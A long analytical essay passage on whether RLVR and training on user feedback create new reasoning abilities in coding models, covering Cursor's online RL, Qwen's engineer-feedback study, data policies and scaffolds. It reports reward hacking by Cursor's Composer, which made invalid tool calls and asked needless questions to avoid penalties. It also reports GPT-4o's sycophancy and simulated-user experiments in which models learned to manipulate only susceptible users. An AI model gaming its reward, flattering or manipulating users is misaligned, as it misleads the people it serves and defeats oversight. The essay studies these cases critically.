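Several teams have argued that RLVR would widen a model's range under better conditions. Nvidia researchers suspected that earlier studies had stayed within one subject, usually mathematics, and had stopped before the model had time to explore. In ProRL, they trained for much longer and reported a wider range. But Wu and colleagues noted that the gain lasted on only a few types of task and may partly reflect better formatting.

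Another proposal is that RLVR creates new skills by combining old ones. Yuan, Chen and colleagues tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), using artificial tasks so that they could control which skills a model started with. The model has to predict the result of applying functions to a string of characters. One function might reverse a word, and another might double its last letter. They report that a model that knows both functions separately can learn through RLVR to apply one to the output of the other. They recommend giving base models basic skills first and then using reinforcement learning to build advanced ones.

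*Select and Improve* (2026) suggests that this depends on whether a model has already learned to link two steps. Its models had learned to evaluate and invert functions in a finite number system. They then practised with RLVR on chains of three to five such problems, each needing the answer to the one before. RLVR extended the skill to longer chains if the models' earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Otherwise it produced no improvement, even though the models could solve each problem alone. A likely reason is that a model that never links two problems will almost never finish a chain of three, so it earns no reward to learn from.

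*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by rewriting pairs of problems so that the second needs the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs averaged 69% accuracy over eight attempts, compared with 40% for one trained on single problems. For 30-billion-parameter models the figures were 78% and 58%. The skill clearly carried over to longer chains, but the models trained on single problems already solved many of them, so the gain could be greater reliability rather than a new ability.

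A more direct approach is to find the problems a model can't solve and help it with a few. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave each of five models 256 tries at a set of training problems and recorded how many tries the first success took. They picked a few problems near or just beyond the limit, had a teacher model write solutions, and fine-tuned the model on those solutions. They then ran ordinary RLVR on problems of suitable difficulty. Each model went through this cycle three times and was fine-tuned on 60 to 103 teacher solutions in total.

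The curriculum raised the share of AIME and MATH questions that models solved within 256 tries by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Across all five models, 538 test problems had been unsolved within 256 tries. After training with the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but no longer solved about 38 others that they had solved before.

This is the largest widening in any of these experiments, but it is partly distillation because the models saw the teacher's solutions. The study doesn't include a comparison with models that saw the solutions but skipped the RLVR, which would help separate the two effects. The starting scores are also oddly low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20.3% of the MATH questions with one try, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 76.0% for the base version of the same model. On the 2024 AIME, Cai's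 starting model solved 23.3% of the problems in 256 tries, barely more than the 20.0% that Zhang's solved in one. Something in the set-up, such as the answer format or a length limit, probably held the models back, and some of the gain may come from removing that handicap, especially since ordinary RLVR did slightly better than the curriculum for this model on two of the three tests.

Help with problems a model cannot solve can also lower its accuracy. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on a fixed number of logic examples. Accuracy rose when the examples were correct solutions that the model had found within a few samples, and fell when they were labelled answers to questions it had never solved. Cai's teacher may have helped more because it wrote out its reasoning in full and worked mostly on problems near the limit of the model's ability.

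### Search questions with dependent steps

Zhai and colleagues tested tool use instead of mathematics, with an agent that can search, read the results and search again. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 questions, half needing two separate searches and half needing a second search that depended on the first. They trained a second copy on prepared example searches for the same questions. Each model then had 64 tries at each of 100 new questions of each type, and at each of 100 MATH questions as a control. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once.

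| Test | Starting model | After RLVR | Gained by RLVR | Lost by RLVR | After training on examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no training | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Two separate searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Two dependent searches | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

On dependent searches, the trained agent did slightly worse than the starting model with one try, at 33.5% against 36.3%. It overtook the starting model at around four tries, and its lead grew with more tries. This is the opposite of what Yue's team saw in mathematics. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RLVR gave the agent abilities outside the starting model's range "at any sampling budget."

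The results don't support such a strong claim. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail 64 times in a row slightly more than half the time, so the starting model may already have been able to solve the five gained problems. The mathematics control shows how easily problems switch between solved and unsolved. Three switched in each direction even though the training included no mathematics. The copy that learned from example searches gained five mathematics problems and lost none, a larger change than the net gain of four on dependent searches.

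If each of the six problems that changed was equally likely to be gained or lost, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Combining both kinds of search question gives ten gained and two lost, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The combined result is suggestive, but it comes from one small model and no longer supports the claim that dependent steps are special.

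The evidence comparing the two training methods is somewhat firmer. On dependent searches, the RLVR agent solved nine problems that the example-trained copy missed, and missed only one that the copy solved. Chance would produce such a split about 2% of the time. On this task, training on examples also made the model's searches much less varied, while RLVR did not. In 64 tries per question, the copy used about 15 different search sequences, compared with 40 for the starting model and 46 for the RLVR agent.

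### What training changes inside a model

Two recent studies examined how RLVR changes a model's behaviour and internal activity. Zhang and colleagues tested a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. RLVR raised its one-try accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. The team then had the base model write solutions, but inserted the trained model's top choice for the next token whenever it differed from the base model's. These substitutions occurred at about 4% of positions and recovered roughly 90% of the accuracy gain.

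The trained model usually began with "Alright, I have this problem", and forcing the base model to start with just "Alright" raised its accuracy to 13.2%. Fixed rules for inserting words like "Wait" did not reproduce the rest of the gain. Using the base model's top choice at the positions where the two models disagreed also failed to reproduce it, reaching only 14.7%.

The base model could evidently do most of the writing and calculation. But the assisted solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% of the tokens is about 250 decisions per solution, and the base model didn't make those decisions well alone. Whether making them well counts as a new ability or as better use of an old one depends on how much one thinks they matter. With 256 tries, the assisted base model solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so a model loses some of the range of problems it can solve during RLVR,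 and part of that loss is avoidable.

In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, and followed the same features through training. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, RLVR mainly strengthened features for layout, such as paragraph breaks, mathematical symbols and the start of a new step. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

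The scores fit this account. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%. When the team ignored format, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. Boosting the layout features in the base model produced about the same improvement without training.

Du and colleagues then took 29 GSM8K problems that a mathematics version of the model got wrong before RLVR and right after it. The base model solved all 29 within 64 tries, and a single random attempt succeeded 23.5% of the time. This is clear evidence that RLVR elicited an existing ability on easy problems, but it has little bearing on hard ones. A few worked examples in the prompt raised the base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached after RLVR. On the harder MATH questions, the examples raised its score only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RLVR raised it to 61.4%.

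When the team trained the general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model for another 2,000 steps, its accuracy, counting correct answers in any format, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The percentages are consistent with a test of 120 problems, which would make the gain 13 problems, so its size is uncertain. They didn't test whether the starting model could have solved those extra problems with more tries.

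They also found a set of features that the model needs for arithmetic. Removing these features made the model much less accurate, but adding them to the base model produced only a small part of the gain from RLVR. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model. RLVR may have taught the model to keep going with calculations it could already start.

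### Random rewards and leaked problems

Some RLVR gains seem to have little to do with the reward. Shao and colleagues found that RLVR could raise some models' scores even when the rewards were spurious, including random ones. Du and colleagues cite this as a case of training that brings out what a model learned in pretraining. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the model can't have learned any from it. Researchers therefore need to compare an RLVR run with one that uses random rewards before they can credit its gain to correct feedback.

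Contamination may explain part of the effect. A model may have memorised leaked answers that it seldom gives, and almost any further training that makes its output more consistent could lead it to give them more often. Repeating the random-reward experiment on newer problems would help test this.

Test questions can also leak into the practice problems. Zhang and colleagues removed duplicates of 2022 and 2023 AIME questions from DAPO-Math-17k, a widely used training set, before testing on those exams. Their model still nearly doubled its score, so this leak doesn't fully explain the improvement. However, the base model may have already seen the questions in its earlier training.

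Du and colleagues saw what looks like memorisation during one long training run. The model's answers to its training problems shrank from 205 tokens to 9 and showed no working, while its reward stayed high. On unfamiliar problems, it still wrote solutions of normal length.

### How far the results reach

Nearly all of this evidence comes from small models with public weights. Du's main experiments used 1.5 billion parameters, Zhang's AIME tests mainly 4 billion, Zhai's agent 7 billion, and Cai's models 7 or 8 billion. Yue's largest model had 32 billion, as did the one tested by Wen, Liu and colleagues, who say that the cost of RLVR has kept most studies at or below that size.

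Results for frontier models could differ in either direction. A stronger base model will occasionally solve more of the hard problems, which gives RLVR more successes to build on. But it also makes it harder to call an ability new, because the base model could already solve more problems given many tries. Large companies can train for longer and on more varied tasks, and can let the model act and respond to feedback within each task. Yue and colleagues say the limit they found might not hold with longer training or this kind of interaction.

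Outsiders usually can't run this test, because companies seldom release the base versions of their best models. The test is also expensive for a company that has both versions, since giving each one 1,024 tries at 500 problems would mean generating more than a million solutions.

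## Products that learn from their users

Companies that sell coding assistants can observe whether programmers find a model's code worth keeping, because their users accept, change and delete it as they work. Tests can't measure this, since they only check whether the code works in the cases they cover. Some of these companies now train on their users' behaviour. This is probably what most people mean when they credit AI progress to developer feedback, and much of the evidence about it comes from the companies that do it.

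Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, has described its training method in unusual detail. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought the company, and the editor became Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). Its engineers' accounts of training appeared under the old name.

### Cursor's training loop

Tab is Cursor's autocomplete. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, a model predicts the next change and, if it is confident enough, displays a suggestion that the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. By comparison, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Many of Tab's requests produce no suggestion, so users make fewer than 400 million judgments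 a day, but the difference in scale is still very large.

Cursor turns each response into a reward. Suppose it wants Tab to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

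which is positive only when p is above 25%. In the online shop, a programmer who has just typed `pages =` above a line about search results probably wants the division that rounds up. If the chance is 60%, the suggestion earns 0.35 on average. On a blank line, where the programmer could do almost anything, the chance might be 10%, and staying silent is better. The real reward also takes account of a suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

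Cursor then updates the model from these rewards, much as GRPO does. The calculation is valid only for suggestions from the version being updated, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect fresh responses. This took 1.5 to 2 hours per round.

In 2022, GitHub's Copilot handled the same problem with a small separate model, according to an analysis by the programmer Parth Thakkar that the Cursor engineers cite. The model scored each suggestion using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead wanted the main model to learn when not to make a suggestion.

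The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. For example, if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new one would show 79, of which they would accept about 30 and reject 49 instead of 70. The model therefore seems to have learned mainly when to show nothing, which helps users who find bad suggestions distracting. The accepted suggestions may also have become longer or more useful, but these two figures don't measure that.

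Composer, Cursor's agent model, does larger jobs, reading files, editing them and running commands in response to a request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains that models like Composer learn primarily in simulated coding environments. It also explains why Cursor adds training on real use: "It's much easier to simulate the computer than the person using it."

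Each round of this training begins with the version of Composer that users already have. Cursor collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it, converts the users' responses into rewards, and adjusts the model's parameters. It then tests the new version, including on its own CursorBench, to make sure that nothing has become much worse. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again. A round takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

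The speed matters for the same reason as with Tab. Rewards from users are noisy, and Cursor needs large batches of them to make any progress. If the responses came from an older version of the model, training would also be more likely to reinforce a behaviour past the point where it stops helping, a form of the over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured.

### Two hacks and their fixes

Composer learned at least two ways to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

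For example, if success earned 1 and failure −1, a real attempt at a task with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.6 on average. Training would make these attempts less likely and replace them with broken calls, which it never penalised. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The other hack is harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question. Before changing the shop's page count, an assistant might reasonably ask whether the owner wants numbered pages or one long scrolling list. But a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed, and the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had left the reward unchanged. Its engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

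Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will object. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but both hacks arose because the reward did not capture what users wanted. Users may not complain when they get a polite question instead of a bad edit, and the engineers caught the second hack by tracking how often Composer edited code.

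### What it means when users keep the code

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions at the same time. The test ran in Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that persist in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

An A/B test is much better evidence of cause than comparing this month's users with last month's. All three changes are improvements, and together they are fair evidence that training on users' reactions made Composer somewhat more useful. The gains are small. If the first figure is relative and users had previously kept 80% of edits, they would now keep about 82%. The published results don't include starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error.

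The share of edits that persist can also rise without the edits improving. Suppose a model gets 80 easy requests and 20 hard ones, and users keep 90% of its edits on the easy ones and 40% on the hard ones. They keep 80 of 100 edits. If the model instead asks a question on 10 of the hard requests, they keep 76 of 90, or 84%. Avoiding just four or five of the hard requests would produce a gain the size of Cursor's. The hack with clarifying questions would have had this effect, though I don't mean that Composer 1.5 did this, and its users also sent fewer dissatisfied messages.

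Feedback can also come too early to reflect a mistake. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. A developer who tests the shop with 101 items may well keep the faulty fix that always adds a page, and a customer will find the empty eleventh page only days later. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer jobs, since users will then judge finished work.

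None of the three measures can distinguish new reasoning abilities from better use of existing ones. Users may keep more edits because the model changes fewer unrelated lines, follows the project's style or gets a familiar kind of fix right more often. These are all useful improvements. To find out whether the model can also solve problems it couldn't solve before, Cursor would need to test it before and after training on the same hard tasks, with many attempts at each, as Yue and colleagues did for RLVR.

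This kind of signal may also teach a model little new reasoning. A user who writes "the last page is empty when there are exactly 100 items" has diagnosed the fault. Once the company converts that message into a low reward, the model learns that its answer was bad but not why. It can learn the right fix only if it later produces one and a user keeps it.

### Qwen's experiment with engineers' replies

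*The Verification Horizon* has a more informative comparison, because the Qwen Team trained models on the same sessions in different ways and tested them on tasks with automatic checks. The 125,528 sessions came from senior software engineers at the company who used a coding assistant in their daily work. A language model labelled 535,737 rounds from these sessions. A round is a user's message and the assistant's complete response.

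The labelling model, Qwen-Plus, labelled each response based on the user's next message. "No, revert it" counted as negative. Rephrasing the same request usually did too, because it suggested that the assistant had misunderstood. Qwen-Plus had to cite the user's own words as evidence and label unclear cases "neutral".

*The Verification Horizon* reports that, excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the signals were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. When an assistant's work is good enough, programmers seldom praise it and instead move on to the next task. Their complaints are much clearer. The labeller had high confidence in 81.8% of the negative labels, compared with 18.7% of the neutral ones. More than half of the complaints concerned faulty execution, and about a fifth concerned misunderstandings.

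The team compared three ways of using this material. Plain fine-tuning trained the model to imitate everything the assistant had written, regardless of how the user reacted. The second method did the same but gave positive passages slightly more weight and negative ones slightly less. The third, a span-level preference method, trained the model away from passages that users rejected.

A span is a continuous passage with the same label, typically the assistant's whole response to one request. For each span, the method divides every token's new probability by its old one and adds up the logarithms of these ratios. The total, r, measures how much more or less likely training has made the model to produce that passage. Rafailov and colleagues used the same ratio to avoid needing a separate reward model, but their method requires two answers to the same question. This method, adapted from KTO,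 needs only one labelled passage, which suits real sessions because users rarely see two answers.

The method then compares r with z, a running average over all the labelled spans. For a positive span, training increases

σ(b × (r − z)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and b sets its steepness. For a negative span, training decreases the same quantity. The curve flattens at both ends, so a passage that is already far above or below the average gets little further push. The model still learns to imitate neutral passages in the ordinary way.

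On SWE-bench Verified, which has flaws, the span-level method scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for plain fine-tuning. Reweighting gained only about one point. On Aone-bench, an internal test of software engineering, the span-level method raised the score from 14.8% to 28.1%. On OctoBench, which tests whether an agent follows the instructions in its scaffold, plain fine-tuning scored 62.3%, while reweighting scored 67.0%, almost as high as the span-level method's 67.4%.

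The Qwen Team found that throwing out the passages users complained about made the model worse. The table shows the average score on three versions of SWE-bench as the weight on these negative passages changed.

| Weight on negative passages | Average score |
|---|---|
| 1.0 (plain fine-tuning) | 41.8% |
| 0.8 | 44.4% |
| 0.5 | 35.1% |
| 0 (passages dropped) | 37.2% |

The team's explanation is that a model can still learn a lot from rejected passages. In the shop, the assistant might find the right function, read the code that uses it, run the tests and then write the fix that always adds a page. The engineer rejects the result, and the whole passage gets a negative label, although only one line was wrong. Dropping the passage also removes the competent search before the mistake. Rejected passages probably come from harder requests too, so a model trained without them would have fewer difficult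 examples to learn from.

The loss of useful material is a convincing explanation in part, but it doesn't explain why a weight of 0.5 did worse than a weight of 0. If it were the only cause, the score at 0.5 should lie between the scores at 0 and 1. Some of the variation may be noise, or the method may be very sensitive to its settings. The team also tried discarding entire sessions that ended in failure or that the user abandoned, but this brought no significant gain either.

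The main comparison shows that using the labels in this way works better than ignoring them. It doesn't show how much the model improved, because it includes no score from before this training. Plain fine-tuning, which imitates raw sessions, may be a weak baseline or even a harmful one. If it lowered the model's score on Aone-bench, part of the 13.3-point gain would only make up for that loss.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the users' contribution. Qwen-Plus wrote the labels after reading the conversation, and it may have noticed mistakes on its own. One could test this by hiding the users' replies and having it label the same responses again. If those labels worked as well, the gain would be due to AI ratings rather than developers. A run with shuffled labels would show how much of the gain comes from the training method itself. The chart also compares only the best version from each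 method, which may favor methods whose versions vary more.

The scores measure complete fixes, with no comparison over many attempts, so they can't show whether the model gained a new ability. A further analysis suggests that much of the change was in how it worked. An AI judge scored the models' conduct on solved and unsolved SWE-bench Verified tasks separately. On solved tasks, the span-level method improved these scores by at most 6.8%. On unsolved tasks, it improved the scores for efficiency by 34.5%, communication by 26.5% and avoiding execution errors by 13.9%. The model gave up pointless retries sooner and explained its difficulties more clearly, and engineers would naturally complain about an assistant that did neither.

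### The OpenHands critic

Most users don't leave even an angry message. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 38,241 conversations from OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. They divided the conversations into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent finished. They could link only 6% of the segments to a pull request with a known outcome, and could measure code survival for only 4%. Code survival is the share of the lines written in a segment that remained in the final merged change.

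They wanted to train a critic, a model that reads a record of an agent's work and predicts whether it succeeded. Because they had only a few thousand outcomes to learn from, they drew up 24 features that a reader could recognise from the record alone, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or causing the user to ask for the code back. OpenAI's o3 labelled every segment for these features without seeing what happened to the code afterwards. The critic, which has 4 billion parameters, learned to predict the features and, where available, the outcome.

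The best critic reached an AUC of 0.69 at predicting code survival. AUC is the chance that a critic scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Critics trained only on benchmark tasks scored 0.45 to 0.48 on real outcomes. Wang and colleagues take this to confirm that passing tests and being useful to people are different things. That is probably true, but this result is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The benchmark-trained critic also did worse than a random choice when picking the best of eight attempts on SWE-bench, so it may simply have been a bad critic.

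On the 148 SWE-bench tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the critic with real-world training picked a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, against 57.9% for a random choice. Across all 500 tasks, the gain is nearly five points, because the choice makes no difference when every attempt has the same result. When the agent stopped at the first attempt the critic approved, it needed 1.35 attempts on average instead of eight, and its success rate on the 148 tasks was still 17.7 points better than chance. These gains are all elicitation, as they were when Lightman's reward model picked among finished solutions.

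Training a model on the selected work had less effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on equal numbers of segments, chosen in three ways, and tested it on the 500 tasks:

| Training material | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 233 (46.6%) |
| Random segments | 231 (46.2%) |
| Segments that the critic rated highly | 239 (47.8%) |
| Segments whose code survived completely | 252 (50.4%) |

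Six extra tasks could easily be luck. The 19 extra tasks from surviving code are more encouraging, and a company with far more data than this experiment's 3,673 segments might do better. The result for random segments shows that imitating records of real use may teach a model nothing, so the missing starting score matters in Qwen's experiment.

### Whose sessions companies train on

GitHub now trains on its users' behaviour as well as on their public code. Since April 24, 2026, GitHub has used interactions with Copilot on its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans to train AI models unless the user opts out. The data can include the user's requests, the code around the cursor, file names, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and suggestions the user accepted or modified. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt.

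Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, the company may train on pieces of private code that Copilot processes while the user is working, but it does not train on private code that is only stored on its servers. It may share the data with Microsoft, its parent company, but not with outside model providers.

GitHub justified the change by saying that it had already trained on interactions from Microsoft employees over the previous year, and that users then accepted more suggestions in several programming languages, but it published no figures. As Tab's results show, a higher acceptance rate can come largely from making fewer suggestions.

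Whether Cursor trains on customers' data depends on a setting called Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company doesn't train on their data when the setting is on, but may use their code, prompts and actions in the editor when it is off. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such policies, found the same rule in September, after Cursor's sale to SpaceX.

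In 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms and asked people on its Free, Pro and Max plans to choose whether it could train on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions, including those in Claude Code. For people who agreed, it extended data retention to five years. The change did not apply to business customers or to developers who pay to use its API.

These policies limit how much of the progress user feedback can explain. GitHub began training on individual users' sessions in April 2026, four months after coding agents had started to work by Karpathy's account, so those sessions can't explain that change. GitHub doesn't share the data with outside providers, so it can't have improved the models they supply to Copilot either. Tab's training and Anthropic's new terms came earlier, so timing alone doesn't rule out a contribution from users of other products.

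The exemptions also affect what models can learn. Large firms tend to have the oldest and most complicated software, but their sessions are mostly exempt. The remaining users may include a larger share of students, hobbyists and freelancers, and what they keep or reject could be a poor guide to what a bank's engineers need. The Qwen Team avoided this problem by studying senior engineers at its own company, though their habits may not be typical of other engineers.

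### When users reward the wrong thing

The best-known failure of training on users' reactions happened in a general chatbot. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

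OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on a mixture of rewards, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, repeated in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

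OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. It is therefore unclear how much of the damage came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone.

An A/B test can miss sycophancy. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users before the release, and they seemed to like it. But the training had rewarded answers that users liked, so the test measured much the same thing as the reward and was unlikely to expose its weakness. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no sycophancy test that could have supported their concern, and it released the model because of the favourable results from users. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let such doubts block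 a release even when the A/B results look good.

Cursor's tests have a milder form of the same problem. The company trains Composer on how users respond to its work and then measures success by whether they keep the edits and how often they sound dissatisfied. Cursor also checks Composer against CursorBench before each release, which offers some protection because the score doesn't depend on whether a particular user was pleased.

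Experiments suggest that the danger can be hard to detect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval from simulated users. The models learned manipulative tactics even when only 2% of the users were susceptible. They learned to recognise those users and behaved normally towards everyone else. A/B tests usually report an average over all users, which would barely show this manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in products.

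Programmers can run the code an AI gives them, so flattery is less likely to mislead them than someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job. Running the code gives less protection against faults that a quick look would miss. In the disputed experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, experienced students could run the programs but still accepted more of the wrong ones after the model was trained, although the reward came from weak tests rather than from users. A developer who reviews an agent's changes to forty files at the end of the day has less time for each file than those students had for each program.

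## Gains from tools, prompts and human correction around a fixed model

A coding product can improve while its model's parameters stay the same. Engineers may give the model a better way to edit files, or users may get better at telling it what went wrong. Either change can raise the success rate, and a chart of scores over time rarely separates these gains from those from training.

### What a scaffold does

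A basic coding scaffold, often called a harness, runs a model in a loop. The model outputs an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model uses that result to choose the next action. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, which explains how the research group runs that benchmark, describes a simple example. The model gets one tool for running commands such as file searches and tests, two for editing files, and a reminder after each turn of how many tokens it has left.

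More elaborate scaffolds shorten old output when the record of the session grows too long, start again after a failed attempt, or have the model write several fixes and pick one. Retrying and choosing among fixes are forms of elicitation that use extra computation.

Developers refine scaffolds largely by observing how they fail. Epoch AI's prompt tells the model not to change the tests, because a model that renames a function and updates the tests to match will fail the original ones. Like the Qwen Team, Epoch AI also blocks internet access and deletes the project's later history.

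In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its scaffold, test environments and token limits together, and scores rose significantly when it retested key models. Anyone who compared an old model's January score with a new model's March score would have credited the new model with the gain from these upgrades.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) automated this refinement. It started with a deliberately simple agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent could run commands, but its editing tool could only display or overwrite a whole file.

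In each round, the system picked an earlier version of the agent, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants. OpenAI's o1 model read the record of a task this version had failed and proposed one general improvement, which the agent then made by editing its own code. The system tested the new version on 10 tasks, then on 50 more if the new version could still edit code, and on another 140 if it looked promising. The system kept every working version, including mediocre ones, because a later improvement might build on them.

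The score on a subset of SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds. The best version could view selected lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. If its fix was empty or changed only test files, it started over, up to a limit of three attempts. Later additions made it generate several attempts and use a model to choose among them.

The search took two weeks and cost about $22,000, and the better agents tended to cost more to run. A version in which the original agent made all the changes reached 39.0%, and one that kept only the latest agent reached 23.0%. Each of these versions cost about $10,000, so some of the full system's advantage may come from spending more.

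The agent may have adapted to the benchmark, especially since o1 was given the hidden tests when it diagnosed failures. Zhang and colleagues looked for hard-coded answers and found none. The new scaffold also raised another model's score on a different coding benchmark (o3-mini on Polyglot, from 14.2% to 28.9%), so much of the improvement was probably general.

The search gained 30 points from a very weak start, which only brought it roughly level with what human engineers had already built. The best open-source scaffold that the benchmark's maintainers had checked scored 51.0% with the same model on the same 200 tasks.

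The scaffold improvements also helped some models much more than others. A separate search on Polyglot with o3-mini produced a scaffold that raised that model's score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The same scaffold raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6% to 36.8%. It may mostly have fixed problems specific to o3-mini.

Researchers have since built several successors. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on an issue.

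### One model under several scaffolds

By 2026, developers could choose among many finished scaffolds, so researchers could ask how much the choice matters. In the most careful comparison, *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never shortens the session's history.

They also reran the same combinations unchanged, which is an essential control because a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified four of the models each solved, with commas separating repeated runs.

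| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36, 37, 36 | 37 | 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 24, 23 | 21, 20 | 27, 27 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 22, 19 | 20, 18 | 18, 18 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 10 | 15, 13 | 11, 11 |

No scaffold was consistently best. Changing the scaffold typically reversed the result on 13% of these tasks, the same share as rerunning the same setup, while changing the model reversed it on 26%. On a larger set of 445 mostly easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 percentage points on average across four models.

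Some combinations did work unusually badly or well. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. One likely reason is that it didn't ask the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. This ended 34 attempts, and all but one failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks but by less than 2 on the larger set.

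These results also bear on Marcus's claim that Claude Code owes its success to hand-written rules. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code did no better on the hard tasks than a scaffold with a single tool, and its lead of about 2 points on the larger set could be chance. Removing Claude Code's file-editing tools or its command line changed the earlier Claude Opus 5's result by at most one hard task. The rules may still make the product safer or more pleasant to use, but they weren't what enabled the model to fix these bugs.

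Costs varied more than scores across the three scaffolds. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But a lighter scaffold can still use more tokens overall. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three.

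In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 points, but the OpenCode scaffold used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose scaffold.

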